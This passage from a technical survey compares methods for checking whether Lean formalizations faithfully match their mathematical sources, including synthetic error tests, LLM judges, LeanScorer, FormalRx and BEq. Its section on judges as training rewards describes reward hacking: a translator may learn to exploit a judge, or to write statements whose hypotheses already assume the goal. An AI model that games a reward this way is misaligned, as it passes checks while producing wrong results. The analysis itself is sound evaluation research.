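The 21 misaligned versions come from six kinds of change. Lu and colleagues illustrate them with the task of showing that a cone with base area b = 30 and height h = 6.5 has volume v = 65.

| Damage | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | b = 31 instead of b = 30 | false |
| Exponent | b² instead of b in the volume formula | false |
| Equality | v ≠ bh/3 instead of v = bh/3 | false |
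| Variable type | integers instead of real numbers | vacuous |
| New variable | an unused real number x | same claim |
| Random pairing | the Lean statement of another problem | unrelated |

With integers, Lean rounds 1/3 down to 0, so the volume would be 0, which contradicts the hypothesis v > 0. But the unused variable changes nothing, so accepting this version is mathematically correct, even though the test counts it as an error.

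None of the six methods is designed to delete a hypothesis or part of a conclusion, so the test provides little evidence about errors such as those in Candidate 2 and the matrix-group statement. The selection test is also easier than choosing among real translations. Apart from random pairings, each damaged version is the reference with one edit, and the edit usually makes an otherwise identical text less predictable. Independent translations also differ in variable names, hypothesis order and choice of definitions, which affect certainty without affecting faithfulness.

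Researchers still use altered numbers to test whether a method detects unfaithful statements. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses seven wrong answers per problem, made by changes such as adding a random number to the correct answer or replacing it with 0. This measures whether the method detects a wrong answer, which is a much narrower task than detecting that a theorem concerns the wrong kind of ideal.

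*FormalRx* gives some indication of how well training on artificial errors carries over to real ones. Its evaluator, FormalRx-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on more varied errors, which a language model inserted into correct statements. *FormalRx* tested both models on such errors and on two human-labeled datasets with naturally occurring ones, EPLA and ConsistencyCheck. The constant-verdict column shows the accuracy of always giving the same verdict, faithful or unfaithful, whichever is right more often.

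| Test data | Constant verdict | Qwen3-8B | FormalRx-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | about 75% | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| ConsistencyCheck | about 67% | 66.8% | 70.2% |
| EPLA | 68.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% |

Training raised accuracy by 9.3 points on inserted errors, but by only 3.4 and 1.5 points on natural ones. *FormalRx* also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for detecting unfaithful statements. F1 falls from 0.88 on inserted errors to 0.60 on ConsistencyCheck and 0.50 on EPLA. Much of that drop reflects the different share of unfaithful statements in each set, since flagging every statement as unfaithful would give an F1 of about 0.86, 0.50 and 0.48, respectively. Faulty references in EPLA may also hide some real improvement.

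*FormalRx* did not include FormalAlign in this comparison. FormalAlign's training used only unrelated statements as misaligned examples, so there is little reason to expect it to transfer better to the subtle errors of current translators.

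## Language models as graders

A language model can also grade a candidate directly. The prompt contains the source statement and the Lean code, and the model returns a verdict, often with a score and an explanation. Such an *LLM judge* needs no reference statement and can be used in any area of mathematics. Researchers have tried to make the verdicts more reliable by repeating the question, splitting it into parts, training models for the task, and combining models from different companies.

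### One prompt, one verdict

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt. It instructs the model to compare the two statements part by part and check whether the Lean code has the right variables, constants and domains, expresses the same relations, keeps the structure of the problem, and includes every condition. The model ends with "Appropriate" or "Inappropriate".

The researchers tested this judge on 98 of Herald's translations of proof problems from China's university entrance examination, the Gaokao. Three experts labeled all 98 independently, agreed on 80, and settled the other 18 by discussion. The judge accepted a translation only if four runs of the prompt all ended in "Appropriate". It accepted every faithful translation, but its precision was only 73%. The published figures imply that a little over half of the translations were faithful, so the judge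 also accepted nearly half of the unfaithful ones. On the same data, back-translation had a higher precision, 93%, but a recall of only 50%.

Some models are stricter judges than others. *FormalRx* reports results for several models on ConsistencyCheck, a set of statements from miniF2F and ProofNet, about a third of which are unfaithful. GPT-5.2 caught 87% of the unfaithful statements, but only 55% of its rejections were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 49%, and 92% of its rejections were correct. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 rejected more than a third of the faithful statements, while Sonnet 4.6 rejected about 2%. GPT-5.2 would suit someone who needs a clean training set and has statements to spare, while Sonnet 4.6 would suit someone who wants to lose few good translations.

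### Majority votes

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers often run it several times and take the majority verdict. As with human reviewers, this reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a statement in 20% of runs. If the runs are independent, the majority of five accepts it only 6% of the time. But if the judge accepts the statement in 80% of runs, because it misreads a Mathlib definition, the majority accepts it 94% of the time. Requiring unanimous acceptance prevents more wrong acceptances but also rejects more faithful candidates, and in the test on the Gaokao problems many errors still passed.

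Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five more times on each of 54 translations it had rejected. A review, described below, had found translation errors in only four of them. The majority of the new runs still rejected 37 of the other 50, and accepted two of the four wrong translations. Most of GPT-5.2's mistakes on these translations were therefore not random errors that a vote could remove.

### LeanScorer

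LeanScorer, which Yu, Zhong and colleagues introduced in the same work, splits the comparison into parts. A language model first lists the conditions and conclusions of the source. In a second call, it compares each item with the Lean code and labels it a match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. It also checks for missing or implicit conditions and labels the result in the same way.

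The program then combines the n labels into one score using a *Sugeno integral*, a method for aggregating several criteria. A match has the value 1, a minor inconsistency 0.5 and a major inconsistency 0. The program sorts the labels from lowest to highest value, v₁ ≤ … ≤ vₙ. For each position i, let sᵢ be the group of labels from position i to the end. Its weight μ(sᵢ) is 0 if it contains a major inconsistency, and otherwise

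μ(sᵢ) = max{ (size of sᵢ / n) × (1 − δk), 0 },

where k is the number of minor inconsistencies in the group, and δ is 0.1 if k is at most 1 and 0.2 otherwise. The score is

S = max over i of min( vᵢ, μ(sᵢ) ),

and LeanScorer accepts the candidate if S is at least 0.6.

One of the researchers' examples has two conditions that match, a conclusion with a minor inconsistency (the sum's index is shifted), and no missing conditions. That makes four labels:

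| Group starts at | Value | Labels in group | Weight | Smaller of value and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minor inconsistency | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| first match | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| second match | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| third match | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.75, so the candidate passes.

With this threshold, LeanScorer accepts a candidate if at least 60% of its labels are matches. A group that starts with a minor inconsistency can't contribute more than 0.5, so a score of 0.6 or more has to come from the matches alone, and k matches out of n labels contribute k/n. This also explains why the F1 score stayed at 0.92 when the researchers varied the value of a minor inconsistency from 0.1 to 0.5, which they present as a sign of robustness. The score fell to 0.88 at 0.6, where minor inconsistencies can start to reach the threshold.

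Under the simpler rule, if the minor inconsistency in the example were a major one, the three matches would still give a score of 0.75. Candidate 2, whose hypotheses are right but whose conclusion lacks a ≠ 1, could pass in the same way. Yu, Zhong and colleagues intend to penalize any major inconsistency strictly, but the printed formula doesn't do this without an additional rule that sets the whole score to 0.

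On the 98 translations, LeanScorer had a precision of 94% and a recall of 89%, much better than the single prompt. The gain seems to come from splitting the statement rather than from the integral, because a plain average of the labels with a cut-off of 0.8 gave the same precision and recall. But the integral depends less on the cut-off. Averaged over cut-offs from 0.1 to 1, its accuracy was 85%, compared with 72% for the plain average. The researchers found the best cut-offs on the same 98 translations, so performance on new translations may be lower.

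### Trained critics and graduate mathematics

CriticLean is a family of language models trained to judge whether Lean code is faithful to its source. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models with general-purpose models on three labeled datasets. Two of the datasets, ConsistencyCheck and CriticLeanBench, contain mostly competition and undergraduate material. The third, MA-Align, is the researchers' own and has 200 items from graduate textbooks, including definitions as well as statements. The open model gpt-oss-120b translated these items. All the translations compile, and the researchers chose them to get a more even balance of faithful and unfaithful ones.

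The table gives accuracy. The "ReForm" prompt comes from earlier work on autoformalization. Patel and colleagues wrote the "few-shot" prompt for GPT-5.2 and included worked examples from their own textbooks.

| Judge | ConsistencyCheck | CriticLeanBench | MA-Align: definitions | MA-Align: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean, 14B | 81.7% | 84.4% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean, 32B | 82.6% | 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
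| gpt-oss-120b, ReForm | 84.9% | 85.4% | 76% | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B, ReForm | 80.9% | 82.4% | 70% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B, few-shot | 71.3% | 59.4% | 68% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2, few-shot | 82.1% | 79.0% | 86% | 80% |

The smaller CriticLean model falls from 84.4% on CriticLeanBench to 56% on graduate-level statements, which is little better than guessing if the labels are nearly balanced. The larger one loses about 11 points. Che and colleagues found a similar weakness in gpt-oss-120b, whose rejections of graduate-level statements were right only about half the time. Graduate-level statements depend on more definitions, and judging them requires knowing how Mathlib states each one. gpt-oss-120b may also have done poorly because it was judging its own translations and may have repeated the misunderstandings that produced the errors.

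GPT-5.2 does best on MA-Align, but the examples in its prompt came from the same textbooks. If the 200 items divide evenly between definitions and statements, it leads the larger CriticLean model by six items in one half and five in the other. Patel and colleagues chose CriticLean to score systems on their full benchmark of about 52,000 textbook items because it is open and cheaper to run. By this measure, the best system they tested translated 9.8% of the statements correctly. That figure is a rough estimate, because CriticLean is wrong on a quarter of such statements.

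The prompt can matter as much as the model. Changing the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on CriticLeanBench by 23 points and raised it on MA-Align's statements by 14. GPT-5.2 judged 82.1% of ConsistencyCheck correctly with the few-shot prompt but 71.0% in *FormalRx*'s evaluation, which used a different prompt and also asked for the type and location of each error. An accuracy reported for "GPT-5.2 as a judge" is therefore specific to the prompt and data used.

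### Separate judges for separate criteria

Zhang, Valentino and colleagues divide the task by criterion. Their score is a weighted sum,

S = w₁ · logic + w₂ · mathematics + w₃ · quality + w₄ · validity,

where each term lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. The first two terms measure how well the candidate preserves the source's logical structure and its mathematical objects. Quality covers matters such as conciseness, and validity is 1 if the proof assistant accepts the code. In the most detailed version, a language model separately assesses nine properties, such as quantifiers, constants and operators, and the program averages the results into the first three terms.

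The researchers used the human rankings described earlier, which cover three formalizations per statement, to compare this method with a single overall grade. They measured how often the judge and a human evaluator agreed on which of two formalizations was better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the separate criteria raised agreement on miniF2F from 60.0% to 72.7% with one evaluator and from 58.7% to 64.0% with the other. The gains on ProofNet were smaller, from 65.3% to 69.3% and from 68.0% to 69.3%. The two evaluators agreed with each other in about 70% of comparisons, so the method agrees with a human about as often as another human does. Larger models had no consistent advantage. On miniF2F, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with both evaluators more often than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did.

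A weighted sum is less suitable for deciding whether a statement is faithful. If all four weights are equal, Candidate 2 would score at least 0.75 even if the judge gave it 0 for logic, because it compiles, is concise and uses the right objects. A faithful translation with one syntax error could get the same score.

The same model also judges every criterion, so one misunderstanding can affect several ratings. On flawed formalizations, the models' ratings for logic, mathematics and quality tended to rise and fall together, whereas a human expert's ratings were nearly unrelated to one another. The researchers found no sign that judges favored translations from their own model family, but they compared GPT-4.1 with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, and a moderate bias would not have changed which model ranked higher.

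### Naming and locating the error

*FormalRx* extends the verdict into a diagnosis. Its model, FormalRx-8B, states whether the candidate is faithful, names the type of error, points to the faulty code and writes a corrected statement. There are 28 error types in three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | logical structure, mathematical objects, concepts | "and" in place of "or" |
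| Constraint | variable and index ranges, premises, conclusions, auxiliary definitions | a sum that starts at the wrong index |
| Implementation | Lean's arithmetic on whole numbers, operator precedence | 3 − 5 = 0 for natural numbers |

One mistake can fit several types, so the types have an order of priority. A type that describes what went wrong takes precedence over one that gives only the location. Candidate 2, for instance, has a defective conclusion, but it should count as an over-weakened statement.

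The training data came from 17,825 correct pairs of a source and a Lean statement. Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors of specified types, and Lean removed the results that did not compile. Claude then reclassified the remaining 56,673 errors, and 52,521 passed this check. People inspected 200 labels and found 98% correct. This check also removes errors that are hard to classify, so the errors in the test set are probably clearer than those real translators make.

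| | Error type (F1) | Location (accuracy) | Correction (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.16 | 39.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| FormalRx-8B | 0.71 | 75.0% | 72.9% |

FormalRx-8B clearly leads the other models only in naming the type of error. It was trained on this taxonomy, while the other models saw it only in a prompt. A correction counts as right if it is identical to the statement before the error was inserted, or if another language model judges the two equivalent. Most of the corrections that passed were identical to the original. Restoring a known original is easier than repairing a real translation, which may have several errors and no single correct version. The datasets of real errors don't label the type or location of each error, so the diagnosis has not been tested on them.

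A person can still check a diagnosis more easily than a bare verdict, because the diagnosis points to a particular piece of code.

### Two judges from different companies

Zhang and colleagues accept a translation if it compiles and two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, each give it at least 9 out of 10. The judges use the same scale as the human reviewers. The researchers prompt them to ignore proofs and small implementation details and to check quantifiers, logical structure, hypotheses and domains. The prompt allows auxiliary definitions, but not empty placeholders, such as a difficult concept defined as `True`.

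The researchers tested the criterion against human verdicts on translations by their own agent and by Aristotle. They also ran LeanScorer on Aristotle's translations, with the same compile results. The table shows how often people confirmed each kind of verdict.

| Metric and translations | Acceptances confirmed | Rejections confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, agent | 67 of 70 (95.7%) | 54 of 67 (80.6%) |
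| Two judges, Aristotle | 44 of 46 (95.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |
| LeanScorer, Aristotle | 36 of 39 (92.3%) | 9 of 20 (45.0%) |

On Aristotle's 59 translations, the two-judge criterion agreed with the human majority 54 times, or 91.5% (95% confidence interval 81.6% to 96.3%). LeanScorer agreed 45 times, or 76.3%. The two-judge criterion alone matched the majority on 11 translations and LeanScorer alone on two, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The gap may partly reflect differences other than design, because LeanScorer ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model, and its threshold came from school-level problems.

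Human reviewers confirm acceptances far more often than rejections. Six of Aristotle's rejected translations did not compile, so their rejections were confirmed automatically. Reviewers confirmed the rejection of only four of the seven that compiled. One faithful translation by the agent states that every contractible space (one that can be continuously shrunk to a point) is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. All four human reviewers gave it 9 or 10. GPT-5.2 gave it 9, but Gemini gave it 5, so the criterion rejected it.

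The cut-off also affects the agent's compile–faithfulness gap, which ranged from 24.7 to 37.9 points when the researchers varied the cut-off from 7 to 10. The ranking of the agent's three tools by their effect on acceptance stayed the same, so comparisons between tools are more robust than any single acceptance rate.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Across all systems and tool settings, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, or 98.7%. This agreement doesn't show that Gemini-2.5-Pro can detect GPT-5.2's mistakes, because two judges will agree on most good translations either way. A more informative measure is how often the second judge rejects a translation that the first wrongly accepted.

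Suppose 30% of the compiling translations are unfaithful, and each judge accepts 10% of the unfaithful translations and 90% of the faithful ones. After one judge, 0.03/(0.03 + 0.63), or 4.5%, of the accepted translations are wrong. Adding a second judge lowers this share to about 0.5% if its errors are independent of the first judge's, but leaves it at 4.5% if both judges make the same errors.

The human audit suggests that the two judges' errors overlap a great deal. An expert scored 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted and found three unfaithful. Gemini, the second judge, had accepted all three and rejected two others, both of which the expert considered faithful. Three errors are too few to measure the overlap precisely.

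One of Aristotle's translations shows how judges can share a mistake. It uses Mathlib's `HasSum` to say that a series of real numbers converges, but `HasSum` requires the series to converge in every order, and therefore absolutely, which the source does not assume. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation. Anyone who reads `HasSum` as the ordinary sum of a series will make this mistake, and models trained on similar text are likely to read it the same way.

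A second judge can still help with particular statements. Gemini gave the faulty matrix-group translation 10 out of 10, and only GPT-5.2's score of 6 kept it from being accepted. The researchers also had a third judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, grade the agent's translations, and it agreed with 120 of 131 acceptances and 54 of 64 rejections. This shows that the results don't depend entirely on two companies' models, but it can't rule out errors that all three models share.

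### What a rejection means

How much a rejection reveals depends on the system that produced the translation. As in the first section, let f be the fraction of faithful translations that the judge wrongly rejects and m the fraction of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. Let e be the share of a system's compiling translations that are unfaithful. Out of N translations:

- eN are unfaithful, and the judge rejects e(1 − m)N of them;
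- (1 − e)N are faithful, and the judge rejects (1 − e)fN of them.

The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

e(1 − m) / ( e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f ).

With f = m = 10%, real errors make up 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, of the rejections for a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or 8%, for one that is wrong 1% of the time. These are the two figures quoted in the first section. The judge has the same error rates in both cases, but the better system produces fewer errors for it to catch and more correct statements for it to reject by mistake. Real errors become a minority of the rejections once e falls below f/(1 − m + f), which is 10% in this example.

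Zhang and colleagues estimated these quantities with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. The first two rows of the table rely on human labels, and the last two on a review by language models. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the last two systems, so the error shares for those systems are minimums.

| System | Unfaithful share of compiling translations | Real errors among rejections | Other translations rejected |
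|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | about 30% | 53 of 64 (83%) | 7.9% |
| Aristotle | about 11% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.4% | 3 of 29 (10%) | at least 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | at least 0.5% | 1 of 25 (4%) | at least 11.3% |

In the last column, the judge's rate of unjustified rejections did not fall as the translators improved. It was higher for the two newest models, partly because the column includes rejections caused by defective textbook statements. The rate from the judge's own errors alone is 7.8% for both models, close to the agent's rate.

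If f and m are known, they can be used to correct a system's score. When the judge accepts a share a of the compiling translations, the faithful share is

(a − m) / (1 − f − m).

GPT-5.2 accepted 189 of GPT-6 Astra's 214 compiling translations, or 88.3%. Estimating the share that is actually correct requires adjusting for f, the share of correct translations the grader rejects, and m, the share of incorrect ones it accepts. If f and m are both 10%, the corrected figure is 98%. If m stays at 10%, the corrected figure is 92% when f is 5% and just over 100%, which is impossible, when f is 12%. The correction needs human labels for the same kind of translations, since values of f and m measured on one system may not apply to another.

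### Reviewing the judge's rejections

GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues had two language models review each rejection. Claude Opus 5.5 agents, with access to Lean and the textbooks, first classified the rejection as a translation error, a mistake by GPT-5.2, or the result of a defective source statement. GPT-6.1 Sol, which could see the first review, then reviewed the translation. If only one reviewer found a translation error, GPT-6.1 Sol looked at both reviews and decided.

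The researchers tested the method on 69 rejected translations that the agent and Aristotle had produced and people had labeled. It flagged 47 of the 57 that most labelers considered unfaithful and four of the 12 that most considered faithful. Two of those four contain real errors, confirmed in Lean, that the majority had missed. One omits the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

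The review attributed 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors, 32 to the judge, 11 to defective source statements and 7 to both the judge and the source. In one case, the source statement is that the permutations (1 2) and (1 2 3) generate the group S₃. Astra wrote the second permutation as a product of two swaps. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 8 out of 10 on the grounds that, in Mathlib, this product is the inverse of the intended cycle. A Lean calculation confirms that GPT-5.2 was wrong. The inverse would hardly have mattered, because a cycle and its inverse generate the same subgroup.

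Opus 5.5's role in the review is a reason for caution because it judged its own translations as well as Astra's. GPT-6.1 Sol made the final decisions and kept its earlier view in 27 of the 28 disputed cases across all the review runs, but it had seen Opus's assessment and comes from the same company as Astra. Counting translation errors flagged by either model raises the total from 4 to 8 of 54. If the review caught as large a share of errors here as it did on the human-labeled translations, there were about five real errors, but stronger translators' errors may be harder to notice.

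Some of the evidence does not depend on either reviewer's opinion. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 rejected one model's translation but accepted an essentially identical one by the other. One pair had identical text but received grades of 10 and 2. For nine of the pairs, Lean verified that the two statements are equivalent, either by unfolding definitions or by directly matching their hypotheses and conclusions. Opus agents wrote the proofs, but a fixed program checked them. These proofs show that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent, but not which verdict was right. Four other proofs are more informative because each shows that a rejected translation is equivalent to one that human reviewers had accepted for the same source.

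Two simple remedies for unjustified rejections did little. When the researchers counted a rejection only if Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation, all four real errors were still rejected, but so were 29 of the other 49 translations that Sonnet had graded. The share of real errors among the rejections rose only from 7% to 12%. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions used in each translation and tested it on human-labeled rejections. It accepted the same 8 of 16 faithful translations with and without the definitions, so missing information about Mathlib does not seem to be the main cause of its unjustified rejections.

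### Judges as training rewards

An LLM judge can also provide the reward for training a translator. Yu, Zhong and colleagues started with Kimina-Autoformalizer and had it write 14 candidates for each problem. A candidate received one point if it compiled and one point if a language-model judge found it appropriate:

reward = judge's verdict (0 or 1) + compiler's verdict (0 or 1).

The training method compares the 14 rewards and makes the candidates with higher rewards more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts a translation that compiles, that translation gets the full two points, the same as a faithful one, so the translator can learn to produce the kinds of statements that the judge misjudges. Because the points are added, a candidate with the right meaning but a syntax error gets the same reward as a valid statement about something else.

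Among translations that passed the compiler and a semantic check, a second stage of training favored those that a prover could prove. This creates another incentive to write the wrong statement. The researchers show a faulty translation in which the goal is to prove that a sequence is arithmetic, but the hypotheses already include that claim. A prover will succeed immediately, so only the semantic check keeps such a statement from being rewarded.

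With six attempts per problem, the share of Gaokao problems with a translation accepted by LeanScorer rose from 49% for the original model to 67% after the first stage of training and 71% after the second. But the researchers say the training signal was also based on LeanScorer, so the final scores do not come from an independent metric.

Human experts gave a less favorable picture. They read translations that LeanScorer had accepted, without knowing which stage of training had produced them.

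| Accepted translations that experts found correct | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gaokao problems | 35 of 50 (70%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| miniF2F | 45 of 50 (90%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |

LeanScorer's precision was 94% on Herald's translations of Gaokao problems, but 70% on translations by a model trained with a judge's reward, after the first stage. If 78% of all the accepted translations were correct after the second stage, the 71% success rate would fall to about 55%.

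This drop is consistent with the translator having learned to exploit the judge, but doesn't prove it. The experts were told to reject weakened statements, which may have made them stricter than those who labeled the earlier sample. Choosing among several attempts also favors translations that LeanScorer wrongly accepts. To test this directly, experts could label accepted translations from both the original and the trained model under the same instructions. If precision was already about 70% before training, the reward didn't cause the drop.

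The second stage does not seem to have made the statements weaker. The share that experts judged correct rose slightly, and the average successful proof grew from 31.3 to 33.4 steps on the Gaokao problems. The proof lengths are less convincing than the expert verdicts because they cover only the problems the prover solved, and solving a few harder ones would also raise the average.

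## Where the metrics disagree on the same outputs

The tests in the preceding sections mostly used different translations and different labels, so we can't use their figures to tell which of two metrics is better. A fair comparison applies several metrics to the same translations, preferably ones that experts have labeled.

### Seven tests on 200 pairs

Liu and colleagues made such a comparison to evaluate BEq. They took 200 compiling translations of ProofNet exercises, 100 from their own model and 100 from OpenAI's o1-preview. Experts discussed each translation alongside its reference and judged 70 of the 200 pairs equivalent. In two of the tests, a language model answered the same prompt 16 times, and the majority answer counted as the verdict. The counts and kappas in the table are calculated from the published rates.

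| Metric | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 70) | Other pairs accepted (of 130) | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0 | 0 | 65.0% | 0 |
| Compiles | 70 | 130 | 35.0% | 0 |
| BLEU, best cut-off | 17 | 10 | 68.5% | 0.19 |
| Vote, InternLM2 (20B) | 66 | 99 | 48.5% | 0.14 |
| Vote, DeepSeek-V2.5 | 60 | 25 | 82.5% | 0.63 |
| Definitional equality | 8 | 0 | 69.0% | 0.14 |
| BEq | 51 | 0 | 90.5% | 0.78 |

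BLEU and definitional equality are barely more accurate than rejecting every pair, which is right 65% of the time. The two are almost equally accurate, but BLEU wrongly accepts ten pairs, while definitional equality wrongly accepts none.

The two votes used the same prompt, yet InternLM2 accepted about three-quarters of the non-equivalent pairs and DeepSeek-V2.5 about a fifth. A vote is also not reliably better than BLEU. On the EPLA dataset, a vote by the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a lower kappa than BLEU. The two tests used different pairs and different judges, so it is unclear which difference changed the ranking.

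BEq and the DeepSeek vote disagreed about many pairs, though the published totals only give limits on how many. BEq missed 19 equivalent pairs. Since the vote accepted 60 equivalent pairs and BEq accepted 51, the vote must have accepted at least nine of those 19. The vote also accepted 25 pairs that weren't equivalent, all of which BEq rejected. BEq was therefore right on 57% to 74% of the pairs that only the vote accepted, and on all of the pairs that only BEq accepted, of which there were at most ten.

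Expert labels are the standard for determining which metric was wrong here, as they were for LeanScorer and the two-judge criterion on Aristotle's translations. At least one of the 70 "equivalent" labels, the one for the exercise about commutative rings, was wrong, and correcting it would turn one of BEq's misses into a correct rejection.

The two metrics are more useful together, because a reviewer could accept whatever BEq accepts and read only the pairs that the vote accepts and BEq rejects. That is 34 to 44 pairs instead of 149, and they include 9 to 19 of the 19 equivalent pairs that BEq missed.

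### Rankings of 65 settings

A metric that misjudges many statements can still rank systems correctly. Poiroux and colleagues tested this on ProofNet#, their corrected version of ProofNet, with 65 combinations of model and method. For each combination, they compared the share of translations that people judged correct with three automatic scores. The *Pearson correlation* between two sets of scores is 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. *Kendall's coefficient* is the share of pairs of combinations that the metric and the human reviewers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts this coefficient into the share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

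| Metric | Pearson | Kendall | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile rate | 0.655 | 0.560 | 78% |
| BEq_L | 0.966 | 0.846 | 92% |
| BEq+ | 0.974 | 0.872 | 94% |

BEq+ thus gets about 6% of the comparisons wrong, and the compile rate about 22%. But the settings share a handful of models, and their human-judged accuracy ranges from about 3% to 45%, so many of the comparisons are easy. A high correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence that a metric can rank two systems of similar quality.

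BEq+ can misrank systems that are closer in accuracy. On the test half of ProofNet#, people accepted 22.8% of GPT-4-turbo's single translations and 28.3% of Llemma-34B's when that model had 50 attempts per statement and a filter for those that compile. BEq+ reverses the order, with 16.8% for GPT-4-turbo and 14.7% for Llemma-34B. The researchers read every translation twice, so the error is very probably BEq+'s. BEq+'s figure is about three-quarters of the human one for GPT-4-turbo but only about half for Llemma-34B.

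### Improvements that BEq+ misses

The fraction of correct translations that BEq+ misses varies, so a user can't correct its scores by scaling them all up by the same factor. The next table shows this by comparing a model's single output with the translation that Self-BLEU selects from 50 filtered samples, again on the test half.

| | People: single | selected | gain | BEq+: single | selected | gain |
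|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3.3% | 12.0% | 8.7 | 3.3% | 9.2% | 5.9 |
| Llemma-7B | 10.9% | 29.3% | 18.4 | 6.5% | 17.9% | 11.4 |
| Llemma-34B | 12.5% | 28.3% | 15.8 | 7.1% | 14.7% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 45.1% | 14.1 | 18.5% | 23.4% | 4.9 |

Sampling and filtering help GPT-4o more than Llama3-8B according to human verdicts, but BEq+ scores show the opposite. BEq+ captures about two-thirds of the human-judged improvement for Llama3-8B but only about a third for GPT-4o.

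The effect is even stronger when only the number of samples changes. On the validation half, going from five samples to 50 raised GPT-4o's human-judged accuracy by 10.4 points but its BEq+ score by only 1.1, from 20.2% to 21.3%. A researcher who relied on BEq+ would conclude that sampling more than five candidates barely helps. The compile rate reflected the improvement better, rising by 18.6 points. Poiroux and colleagues suggest that it can probably stand in for accuracy when comparing experiments with a single model.

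That advice doesn't help in comparing ways of choosing among translations that all compile, because the compile rate is the same for each. For Llemma-7B on the validation half, choosing with Self-BLEU instead of at random raised human-judged accuracy by 6.6 points and left the compile rate unchanged. The BEq+ score also rose, from 7.7% to 11.5%.

The researchers don't explain why BEq+ misses so much of GPT-4o's improvement, but one plausible reason is statement length. BEq+ misses more faithful candidates when the reference is long, and the exercises that GPT-4o translates correctly only after many attempts are probably harder and longer than average.

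### Reversed rankings

The compile rate can also rank two models in the wrong order. In the setup described earlier, with 50 samples per statement, Llemma-34B's outputs compile far more often than GPT-4o's, but people judged them much less accurate. BEq+ ranks the models correctly, with 13.1% for Llemma-34B and 21.3% for GPT-4o, although both scores are far too low.

Nobody labeled the translations in the other reversals, so it is harder to tell which metric is wrong. One reversal is on Con-NF, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 961 statements about set theory. A model they trained on Lean Workbook's competition problems produced 270 compiling translations in one attempt per statement, and BEq accepted nine of them. DeepSeek-V2.5, prompted with three examples, produced only 90, and BEq accepted 27. For the trained model to be as good as DeepSeek, BEq would have to have missed at least two-thirds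 of the trained model's equivalent translations. In the human check of Con-NF translations described earlier, BEq missed four of 162. Unless the trained model's output is very unusual, the compile rate ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Poiroux and colleagues' RLM25, a set of 619 research-level statements, shows a similar reversal, but the result is less conclusive because the models saw only the English statements, without the definitions from the surrounding Lean files.

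| | Compiles | BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B, examples in the prompt | 5.06% | 2.78% |
| Llemma-7B, trained on Lean Workbook | 23.06% | 1.13% |
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 10.55% | 1.50% |

Training on Lean Workbook raised Llemma-7B's compile rate more than fourfold and cut its BEq+ score by more than half. It is tempting to conclude that the model learned to write valid Lean about the wrong things. But the trained model has many more compiling translations that BEq+ rejected, almost 22% of all statements compared with about 2%. Suppose a share s of these rejected translations is faithful for both models. Their true accuracies are equal when

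2.78 + 2.28s = 1.13 + 21.93s,

which gives s of about 8%. On ProofNetVerif, about a fifth of the candidates that BEq+ rejected were faithful. The share is probably lower on RLM25, because a model can hardly write a faithful statement about a concept whose definition it hasn't seen. Whether it is lower than 8% is a question for someone who reads the translations.

The disagreement disappears when the prompt includes the earlier contents of each Lean file without the proofs. The untrained Llemma-7B then scores slightly higher than the trained version on both metrics. 55.96% of its statements compile, compared with 53.89% for the trained version, and it scores 24.16% on BEq+, compared with 23.55%.

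### The signal-coverage matrix

Newer translators show a similar split between a symbolic metric and a more lenient judge. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) sorts translations by whether Lean accepts them and whether the language model Claude Opus 4.7 considers them equivalent to the reference. If a translation doesn't compile, Opus judges whether it would be equivalent with its errors fixed. The table gives the results for 186 ProofNet# exercises that DeepSeek V4-Pro translated in one attempt.

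| | Opus: equivalent | Opus: not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 95 (true success) | 16 (semantic-only failure) |
| Does not compile | 61 (type-only failure) | 14 (both fail) |

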